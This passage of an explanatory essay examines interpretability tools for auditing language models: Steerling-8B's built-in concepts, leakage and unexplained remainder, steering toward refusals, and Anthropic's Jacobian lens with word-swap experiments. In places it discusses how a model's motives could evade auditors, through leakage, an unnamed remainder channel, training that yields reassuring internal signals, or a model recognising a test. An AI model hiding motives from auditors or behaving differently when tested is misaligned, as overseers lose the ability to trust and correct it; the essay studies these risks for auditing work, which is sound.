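Those scores come late in the process. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in any order within blocks of 64. Most current models write strictly from left to right. It has 32 transformer layers, and after the last of them each position has an activation, h. An ordinary model would turn h directly into scores for the possible tokens. Steerling-8B first writes it as a sum of three parts:

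h = known concepts + discovered concepts + unexplained remainder.

The model has 33,732 known concepts, which have labels, and 101,196 discovered concepts, which are further directions it learns without labels. Each concept has a fixed direction and, at each position, a score between 0 and 1. The direction is multiplied by the score and added to the sum. The remainder is the part that the concepts do not reproduce. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

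In the toy model of the first section, the activation was (3, 4, 2). Suppose "lethal dose" is a known concept with direction (3, 4, 0) and a score of 0.9, and a discovered concept has direction (0, 0, 2) and a score of 0.8. Together they supply (2.7, 3.6, 1.6), which leaves a remainder of (0.3, 0.4, 0.4). Now suppose the output layer scores the word "cannot" with the weights (1, 0.5, 1). One concept's contribution to one word is

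concept score × (concept direction · word weights),

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. For "lethal dose" and "cannot", this is

0.9 × (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 1) = 4.5.

The discovered concept contributes 1.6 and the remainder 0.9, so the total score for "cannot" is 7. If an auditor deletes the "lethal dose" term and leaves the other two alone, the score falls to 2.5. This result is exact because everything after the concepts is linear.

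### The training losses

Guide Labs trained the model on a weighted sum of four errors, or losses. One is the ordinary error in predicting masked tokens. Another compares the known concepts' scores with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so training uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage:

1 − (1 − score at token 1) × (1 − score at token 2) × ...

With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tokens, the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.838. Scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same probability. So the label gives the concept a meaning across the passage but doesn't determine what its score means at a particular word. Given this training, it makes sense that Guide Labs adds up contributions over a whole passage when it reports which concepts produced a piece of text.

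The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, which shrinks the remainder. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts so that the model doesn't store the same information in both, but it detects only linear relationships. The developers also deleted the remainder at random during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, to discourage the network from relying on it.

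To protect against leakage, training replaced the model's predicted concept scores with the true labels before computing the output, every time at the start and then half the time for the rest of the main run. In small trial runs, removing the labels entirely made the concepts worse. A language model rated how well the words each concept promoted matched the concept's name, and the average stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the labels were still used half the time.

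In a shorter final stage, the developers phased out the labels so that training would match use. The average rating was 3.73 at the start of that stage and 3.77 at the end. This is reassuring about the concepts' directions, but the rating can't detect leakage. In the pharmacy example, "lethal dose" could promote all the right words while the difference between scores of 0.73 and 0.71 still signaled a test. None of the company's four main interpretability measures checks a known concept's score for such extra information.

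The discovered concepts have no names when training ends. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how Guide Labs names them from the words they promote most strongly. One promotes British spellings, another promotes words for "you" in six languages, and another responds to broken text encoding. The discovered concepts were less coherent than the known concepts on a score calculated from the model's own representations, typically 0.20–0.30 compared with 0.35–0.45, though a language model rated the two groups as similarly crisp. For an auditor, these are recovered concepts, even though the architecture provides a place for them. Their names are hypotheses formed after training and need the same tests as names for states in any other model.

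### How much the concepts carry

Guide Labs measures coverage by adding the sizes of the three contributions to a word's score and taking the share that comes from concepts. In the toy example this is (4.5 + 1.6) / (4.5 + 1.6 + 0.9), or 87%. Steerling-8B averages 87.6% on held-out text.

The 87.6% figure counts known and discovered concepts together, so it is an upper limit on the share that belongs to concepts named before training. In the toy example, the labelled concept alone supplies only 64%.

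The measure can also overstate the concepts' role because it ignores the signs of contributions. If the known concepts contributed +10 to a word, the discovered concepts −9 and the remainder +1, the measure would give 19/20, or 95%. But the word's total score would be 2, and half of that would come from the remainder. An average share can't show how often large contributions cancel like this in Steerling-8B.

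Removing the remainder from the trained model is a more direct test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described an earlier version of the design with no remainder, in which every prediction had to pass through concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in a smaller model and kept the remainder. The version trained without it did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, scoring about 31% compared with about 36% for the version trained with it.

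These results are compatible, since the remainder may help a network learn even if the finished model can answer many multiple-choice questions without it. But the remainder leaves auditors of the finished model with an unnamed channel that the original design was meant to close. A motive that matters in rare cases could pass through that channel without affecting a benchmark average.

The design could explain why Basu and colleagues found that nearly all of the model's concept values were close to zero. If only 32 of 33,732 known concepts can be active at a position, about 99.9% of them contribute nothing there. Nearly all values would then be close to zero even if the few active concepts largely determined the output. Basu and colleagues' failed corrections are stronger evidence that the named concepts contributed little.

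### The cost in capability

Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, using both the diffusion design and the usual left-to-right one. It concludes that the module reduces performance slightly, by an amount that doesn't grow with model size. As a test, it used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's error in predicting text. The forecast was 2.61, and the actual error was 2.72.

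The forecast is impressive because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models used to make it. The claim of a fixed penalty has less support. The comparison models used between 6 × 10^18 and about 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, a range of about 50-fold, and there is no version of Steerling-8B without the concept module to compare it with. Over the tested range, error fell faster in models that had the module. The company attributes this to the module's burden on the smallest models. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

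The company also reports that interpretability improves with scale, and all four of its measures did improve as computation increased. However, the share carried by concepts was 87.6%, below the forecast of 91.9%, so the remainder's share was about 50% larger than expected.

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B on standard benchmarks with open models of similar size that had used more computation. The scores below are percentages.

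| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Sensible continuations (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 75.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 83.8 |
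| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 79.1 |

The company says Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained on comparable budgets. This is true of LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, another diffusion model, which scored ten points higher. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends on the mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, it averages 61.8, behind LLaMA 2 at 64.0 and DeepSeek at 64.3. The models also differ in training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the built-in concepts. It shows that a model with such concepts can be usable at this size, though none of the models in the table is near the current frontier.

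### Steering and suppression

If a concept's name is accurate, adding its direction to the model's layers, known as steering, should make the model write about that concept. Steering initially worked poorly. After the main training run, Guide Labs steered the model with 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt did better overall, with scores of 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered.

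The company attributes this to the absence of such interventions in training, so it added two objectives in the final stage. One rewarded a high score for a concept when its direction had been added, and the other rewarded output containing words typical of the concept. Steering scores then improved to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a separate test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, in which steering raised the concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

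These results support the concepts' names. Like all steering results, they are weaker evidence about what causes the model's ordinary outputs, especially since the developers trained the model to respond to steering.

Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it makes the words that the concept promotes less likely, but it also makes the words that the concept opposes more likely. When Guide Labs did this for a concept about publishing, the scores of "ISBN" and "Penguin" fell as intended, but those of "problem" and "breakpoint" rose. The company therefore lowers only the scores of words that the concept promotes, and also pushes earlier activations away from the concept.

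The adjustment to the word scores is the same size whether or not the concept was active, so it works somewhat like a word filter. It could remove talk of publishing from a text even if the concept had played no part in producing that text. To test whether the concept played a part, an auditor would need to delete the contribution it actually made on that run.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a test on a sample of prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset. Researchers suppressed concepts in the model and steered it towards a refusal by copying the pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the harmful prompt. The share of prompts that drew harmful responses fell from 80% to 29%. The company says this beat a LLaMA-8B model finetuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

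This looks promising as a way to control outputs, but all the prompts came from harmful categories, so the result doesn't show how often the method would block harmless requests. Like the other steering results, this one is limited evidence of what caused the original answers.

### Causality by construction

Guide Labs argues that methods applied after training can't guarantee that the model uses the concepts they find, whereas the concepts in its own models lie on the path to the output. It sets out five conditions for what it calls inherent interpretability. The concepts must be part of the computation, their reported contributions must predict the effect of changing them, and training must have prepared the model for those changes. Each name must also describe its concept accurately, and the concepts together must account for enough of the prediction. The architecture can guarantee the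 first two conditions, but the rest depend on training and have to be tested.

In *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect. The post likens this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same internal signals that people use to check it. Such training could teach the model to produce reassuring signals while the computation that determines its outputs happens elsewhere in the model.

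Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because deleting a concept's term does change the word scores, by an amount that an auditor can calculate beforehand. But the same guarantee is available in an ordinary model with no concept module. For example, an auditor could take the toy activation (3, 4, 2) from such a model, choose the direction (1, 0, 0), and call it "cookery". The activation equals (1, 0, 0) plus a remainder of (2, 4, 2). "Cookery" now contributes exactly 1 to the score of the word "cannot", and deleting it lowers that score by exactly 1, even though the name is meaningless.

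Steerling-8B's arithmetic has the same form. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original activation, and the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the split. If an auditor sets "lethal dose" to 0 and then recalculates the remainder, the remainder absorbs the change and the output stays the same. The concept has its exact effect only if the auditor keeps the remainder at its old value.

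The known concepts therefore differ from "cookery" in how they were trained, and the case for them rests on measurements, some of which are encouraging. The model's scores for known concepts agree well with the labels on new text, with an AUROC of 96.2% according to Guide Labs. The concepts also mostly promote words that fit their names. The average rating for this had already reached 3.73 out of 5 before the company trained the model to express concepts on demand, and no earlier objective had rewarded it directly. Such a fit would be less likely if the model matched the labels but produced its outputs by other means. Removing the remainder has only a small effect, which also suggests that the outputs depend on the known concepts, although much of that result may be due to the discovered concepts.

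A more serious version of the objection is that a concept's score can contain information its name doesn't mention, a problem called leakage. Guide Labs concedes that leakage can occur even when its causal guarantee holds, and gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The reported contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but the name would describe only part of what the concept encodes. An auditor checking a hiring model for bias would see "sports" affecting a decision and might have no reason to object.

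Even with accurate and complete names for the concepts, an auditor may not learn how the model reached its answer, because the concepts appear after the last of 32 layers, when most of the computation is over. Guide Labs shows the concepts that contributed most to part of the model's answer to the question "Should I put all my savings into one stock?", including "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the subject and style of the text the model is about to write, but give little idea of how it arrived at its advice.

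The same would apply to a refusal that an auditor needs to explain. Suppose one layer detects a dangerous request and another detects a test, and either can lead to a refusal. By the last layer, both routes might activate the same concept, such as "polite refusal", which contributes strongly to the output "cannot". The reported contribution would be exact but identical in both cases. To tell which route led to the refusal, the auditor would need named states in earlier layers, or evidence about what raised the final score.

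Guide Labs says its guarantee applies to particular questions about attribution and doesn't make the whole model understandable. It also notes that its concepts mostly describe the content of passages. A list built for auditing would need concepts such as "this is a test" or "the user is mistaken". Labels for these are much harder to obtain because they concern the model's view of its situation, which can't be determined just by reading the text.

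### Other designs with a required internal state

A bottleneck can also consist of ordinary text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a caption describes an image and a classifier receives only the caption. For the 20 types of image that the system most often got wrong, the researchers added one concept associated with the correct answer to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points across datasets, for instance from 60.6% to 72.8% on pictures of flowers. This confirms that the classifier uses the words in the caption, but the size of the gain is less informative because the added concept hints at the right answer. Anyone can read such a bottleneck, though a caption can also leak information through the choice between two synonyms.

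Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, built small networks in which a required internal state also leaves evidence in the output. Each network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and must compute two intermediate values before it answers. In arithmetic that wraps around at 16, the first value is a + b + c, and the second is 5 times the first plus d. The answer is the remainder when the second value is divided by 8. The part of the network that computes the second value receives only the first value and d, and the part that gives the answer receives only the second value, so the network cannot bypass either one. Each intermediate value is limited to 16 possibilities, so small numerical differences, such as 0.73 versus 0.71, cannot carry extra information.

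For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, the first value is 4, the second is 21 − 16 = 5, and the answer is 5. Belay then replaces the 4 with 12. The second value becomes 61 − 48 = 13, and the answer is still 5, because 13 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. The two runs have the same input and answer but different internal states, so nobody could distinguish them by the answer alone.

To make the network's internal states distinguishable, trusted software records which state the network used and protects the record with a secret key. The recorded state slightly changes the odds of certain word choices in a short written report, such as "Here" or "Now" at the start of a sentence. A detector adds up these preferences over several reports to work out which state occurred. It succeeded on all 128 pairs of runs in an open test and all 128 in a sealed one, for both a simple network and a small transformer.

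The text is evidence of the state only if the recording software reports the state accurately, since that software, not the arithmetic itself, puts the signal into the words. If it does, the method could let an outside auditor confirm which of several known routes a model took without access to its activations. The method also needs a suitable intermediate state to record, which a model may not have. Belay trained three more transformers on the answers alone, without requiring the two intermediate values. All three learned the task perfectly, but in the one Belay examined, linear probes found no suitable intermediate state to verify.

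## The Jacobian lens: reading single words from a trained model

Most language models have no built-in concepts, so an auditor who wants named states has to recover them from the trained network. The tokens in the model's vocabulary can serve as one set of names. A model scores every token at the end of its computation, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, extends this scoring to activations in earlier layers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). When a Claude model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returns "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

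### From a nudge to a list of words

If researchers slightly increase one number in the activation at one layer and one position in a text, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activation at the same position. It can also alter the final activations at later positions, because those positions draw on earlier ones. Dividing the change in each final number by the size of the increase gives a rate. A Jacobian is a table of these rates for every pair of an original number and a final number. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the rates directly, so researchers don't have to change the numbers one by one.

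Gurnee and colleagues compute these tables for a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, and average them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts and all positions t and t′, where t′ ≥ t.

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the nudge, and t′ is the position where the effect appears. The activation at the nudged layer and position is h_ℓ,t, the final activation is h_final,t′, and the fraction is the Jacobian that links them. The result, J_ℓ, is one square table per layer. To read an activation h_ℓ, researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own last steps:

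lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The function norm rescales the numbers the same way the model does before it scores tokens. W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row of weights per token and turns the rescaled numbers into scores. Softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, without changing their ranking.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has only two words. At the final layer, the first number is the score for "danger" and the second is the score for "test". An earlier layer stores the two concepts the other way round, with "test" first. Researchers compute its Jacobian on two texts, one about nuclear tests and one about fire drills:

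| Effect of raising a number by 1 | Nuclear tests | Fire drills | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, on "danger" | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| First number, on "test" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second number, on "danger" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second number, on "test" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a new text produces the activation (1, 3), the averaged rates give "danger" a score of 0 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3 and "test" a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1. If we skip the rescaling, softmax turns these scores into 88% and 12%, so "danger" ranks first.

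The example also shows why the Jacobians are averaged. Thinking of a test makes "danger" more likely in a text about nuclear tests and less likely in a text about fire drills. The same activation would score 5 for "danger" with the first text's Jacobian alone and 1 with the second's. Averaging cancels these differences, which come from what each text does with the idea of a test, and keeps the effects that hold across contexts. A high score therefore means that the activation generally disposes the model to say a word, now or later, whether or not it is about to say it here. But if tests made "danger" more likely in most of the thousand texts, the average would keep that association, and an activation that held only "test" would also score for "danger".

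Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it processes "Jordan", several words before it could use the fact, so a method that considered only the next token would probably miss it. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better in Anthropic's tests than the logit lens, an older method.

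Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives one row per token, and each row is a concept direction like those in the first section's toy model. In the two-word example, the direction for "danger" is (0, 1) and for "test" is (1, 0). *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows that how the lens ranks the words depends only on the activation's reading along each direction, if the direction includes the rescaling step's fixed weights.

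The lens takes few resources by the standards of the field because it requires no labels and no second model to train. With only ten texts, Gurnee and colleagues got better results than with two older lenses. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with 25 texts.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published in 2020, skips the Jacobian and scores an intermediate activation as if it were final:

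logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)).

This works if the earlier layer stores concepts the same way as the final layer. In the two-word example it does not, so the logit lens scores "danger" at 1 and "test" at 3, when "danger" should score higher. In real models, later layers resemble the final layer more closely, so the logit lens works well there and less well in earlier layers.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words for body parts replaced it.

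A tuned lens also corrects for differences between layers, but learns the correction by training. In the notation of *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), lenses of this kind have the form

softmax(W_U · norm(L_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)),

where L_ℓ is a learned table and b_ℓ is a learned list of numbers that stays the same for every input. Training adjusts both until the result matches the model's eventual output. This makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the next token, and a poor tool for finding the steps that lead to it. On one prompt that required the model to think of Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 on a scale where the last layer is 100. In the early layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which takes no account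 of the input.

Nanda explains the difference between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens using the example of basketball. Training a tuned lens is a form of regression, which finds what the final layer usually contains when an earlier activation represents basketball, including inferences made only in later layers. A Jacobian measures what would change if the activation represented basketball very slightly more strongly. A change that small doesn't trigger further inferences, so the result stays closer to what the activation already contains.

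Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six kinds of prompt where they knew which unspoken word the model should compute on the way to its answer. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six. It beat the logit lens modestly on two, including multi-step factual questions, and substantially on the other four.

There are fewer independent comparisons, and their results are more mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) ran both lenses on Minerva-7B under identical conditions to find words the model suppressed. The J-lens found slightly more in each of four layer ranges: 14 against 12, 23 against 20, 25 against 21, and 17 against 15.

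A self-described beginner reports a failed replication in a post called *J-Lens*. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. However, the main test measured how well each lens recovered the model's own next token, and Anthropic's researchers also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at that. The second test is stronger evidence against the J-lens, which was also worse at anticipating the next five tokens even though its design takes later positions into account. Neither test measured how well the lenses recover unspoken intermediate words. The post is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on small, old models, but it is weak evidence against the results on larger ones.

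### The J-space

A ranked list includes near-duplicates, because the directions for related words overlap. To get an inventory of what an activation holds, researchers need to break it into parts, but the result is ambiguous. Suppose the directions for "danger", "medicine" and "poison" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is three times "danger" plus four times "medicine", but it is also exactly five times "poison". A real model's vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so almost any activation can be broken down in countless ways.

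Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many words a description may use. They define the J-space as the set of all activations of the form

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k,

where each v is the J-lens direction of some token, no weight a is negative, and k is small, usually 25 or less. If k is 1, the activation (3, 4) belongs to the J-space as "poison". An activation that doesn't fit this form has a J-space component, the nearest point that does, and a remainder. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a separate region of the network or a fixed set of dimensions. Geometrically, it is a collection of cones, one for each possible choice of k words.

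The researchers set the limit by adding directions to the description of an activation until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median limit was about 25 directions. The first section's figure of at most 10% of an activation's variance is how much those directions explained beyond what an equal number of random directions did. Most of the remaining variance seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping.

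Twenty-five active directions also do not mean 25 separate thoughts. When a Claude model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the directions for "whale", "fish" and "submarine" were already active. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 at any comma, even counting words that appeared at just one layer. With lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words appeared by the time the model had read the first few. The model was probably representing the category itself, which the lens can show only as a set of words belonging to it.

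The size of the J-space depends on depth. On the scale from 0 to 100, readouts before about layer 38 are mostly noise, and almost no directions are active in the first third of the model. Between about layers 38 and 92, the top words persist from one position to the next and often differ from both the input and the upcoming output. In the last few layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once.

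### Writing with the same directions

Researchers can also use J-lens directions to change an activation, and they steer and ablate with them as with any other concept direction. A coordinate swap exchanges one word for another within a single run, so it needs no second prompt to supply the replacement. If v_s is the direction to replace and v_t is the direction to put in its place, the procedure for an activation h is

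V = [v_s v_t], c = V†h, new h = h + V(σ(c) − c).

V is a matrix whose columns are the two directions. Multiplying h by its pseudoinverse, V†, gives the amounts of the two directions that best reproduce h. These amounts are the two entries of c, and σ swaps them.

For example, let "spider" have the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the activation be (5, 0, 2). An ordinary reading gives 5 for "spider" but also 3 for "ant", because the two directions overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this and gives c = (5, 0). After the exchange, σ(c) is (0, 5), and the new activation is

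(5, 0, 2) − 5 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2).

The third number stays at 2 because neither direction uses it. When the researchers made this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6.

This kind of experiment is necessary even though J-lens directions come from causal effects, because those effects are averages over a thousand unrelated texts. A direction that usually matters may play no part in the answer an auditor wants to explain. Nanda adds that errors in the directions probably do more harm in writing than in reading. Removing an imprecise direction removes only part of a concept, and steering harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

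### What the average approximates

Gurnee and colleagues call J_ℓ "the principled correction" to the logit lens. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examine what that correction amounts to mathematically. There are two natural ways to summarise a curved relationship by a straight line. One is to average the slope of the curve over the data, which is how the J-lens works. The other is to fit the line that leaves the smallest squared error. For an activation h and a later output f(h), their theorem states that

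average slope of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

if h follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how quantities vary together, and the right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting line.

Without the Gaussian condition, a function's average slope can differ from the slope of its best-fitting line. Let f(h) = h³, whose slope at any point is 3h². If h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is always either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the best line through the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1, so averaging gives a line three times too steep.

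The J-lens is therefore the best linear readout only under a condition that real activations don't meet exactly. Yan and colleagues separate two errors. One is the gap between the average slope and the best line, and the other is the curvature that no line can capture. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which could explain why readouts from early layers are so noisy.

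They also found that pairs of positions contribute unequally to the average. A small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total Jacobian strength. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or its neighbours, which mainly helps to predict the next token. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

When Yan and colleagues built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the intermediate word reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered the average to 16.5. The filter didn't help on multi-step factual questions, where the average fell from 16.6 to 16.4. The evidence comes from one model and lenses built from 200 texts, and they describe the work as unfinished.

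Their theorem is hard to reconcile with Nanda's explanation of why Jacobians work better than regression. If the theorem's conditions held, averaging Jacobians and fitting a regression to the same output would give the same table, and the J-lens would pick up later inferences as readily as the regression does. One condition clearly fails, because a model's output also depends on activations at other positions. A Jacobian holds those fixed, whereas a regression includes the effects of any that tend to vary with the activation being read. The J-lens's departure from the best-fitting line may therefore be part of what makes it better at showing intermediate steps, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a lens with a smaller fitting error is better.

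It is also unclear whether the early layers really lack verbalisable content. Gurnee and colleagues have one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on the lens. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it settled near one country or the other, which suggests that something in the model changes at that depth.

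On the other hand, *R-Lens* describes a modified J-lens that limits the errors that build up in the backward pass, the calculation that produces the Jacobians. It gives clearer readouts in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses altogether. At least part of the apparent emptiness of early layers therefore comes from the J-lens itself, so an auditor who finds no sign of "test" in an early layer can't conclude that the model hasn't yet recognised a test.

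### Limits of single-word readouts

The J-lens can name only what has a single token. "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in text that a model processes, appears as two words, and "blackmail" appears as "black". Gong and colleagues tested a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Llama-3.1-8B has to represent a black hole to answer "event horizon", but the lens shows only "black", ranked eighth, which could equally refer to black coffee. The available names also vary between models. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda found that one meaning "what does it mean" appeared when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences. A model without such a token might represent the same thing, but the lens couldn't show it.

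Researchers have proposed several ways round this:

- The template lens, from Gurnee and colleagues, covers about 12,700 chosen words. For each one, Claude writes passages that lead up to the word, and the researchers derive a direction from the model's average activation just before it would appear. This recovers "blackmail" whole, but the method relies on correlations, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer.
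- The oracle lens, from the same team, trains two further models to describe an activation in short phrases without a fixed list. On a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. It costs far more than the J-lens.
- The Concept Lens of Gong and colleagues starts from first tokens such as "black", has the model complete them into candidate phrases with the original prompt in view, and scores each phrase against the activation.

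On 2,400 prompts and five open-weight models, the Concept Lens placed the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from J-lens readouts and 54.5% when it started from R-lens readouts, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate was between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and the lens. Ranking the right phrase highly is therefore much easier than generating it, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a motive nobody has anticipated.

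Even a complete list of concept names would leave out how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about a spider's legs or a story about eight spiders. In the refusal example from the first section, a readout of "danger", "test" and "refuse" would fit equally well whether the model notices the test but refuses because the request is dangerous, or refuses because it expects a test of how it handles danger.

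At some positions, the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these words reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They also haven't measured how often this happens.

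## Experiments on whether the recovered words drive the model's answers

The Jacobian lens detects "spider" in the middle layers of a Claude model that is about to output the number of legs a web-spinning animal has. The model may have identified the animal first and then recalled its number of legs, or "spider" may be a by-product of processing text about webs that doesn't affect the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the word and checked whether the answer changed too.

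*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that used a coordinate swap to exchange "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal states at every token position, then let the model finish its computation. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. Neither animal's name appears in the prompt, and the researchers did not edit the numbers. A swap that merely damaged the computation might have produced an unrelated answer, such as "10" or "many".

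Similar swaps redirected other unspoken steps. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme it with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "light" and also changed "coming" to "morning", which shows that the planned word had influenced the word before it.

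Another prompt listed the model's past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said whether the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the lens at the final full stop, and replacing either with the other reversed the model's next choice. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds this example particularly compelling because he sees no good reason for the model to store such a decision at a full stop if it is only predicting the next token.

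Nanda is more cautious about an example in Chinese. The model answered "big" in Chinese when asked for the opposite of "small". Replacing the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long". He expects the directions for a word and its translation to overlap, so this swap may have altered the Chinese answer directly.

### Fifty two-step questions

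For a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 factual prompts that each require one unspoken intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for a test that accepts only one answer out of the whole vocabulary.

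The J-lens also did better than the older lenses in these experiments. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions changed the answer substantially less often than J-lens swaps on all three models. On two-step questions, ablating a J-lens direction disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either older lens. So the J-lens directions are probably closer to the ones the model computes with.

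A swap can fail even when the word does influence the model's answer. If the J-lens direction only partly matches the one the model uses, some of the original concept remains after the swap. Names that take several tokens are especially hard to swap. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and no swap of the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" makes it answer "German". A swap with the template lens, which has directions for whole words, does produce "German". On a larger set of prompts, J-lens swaps became much less successful as the names grew longer, while template-lens swaps did not.

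### Is the effect built into the method?

J-lens directions come from measurements of how activations affect the output, so it may seem unsurprising that changing an activation along one of them changes the output.

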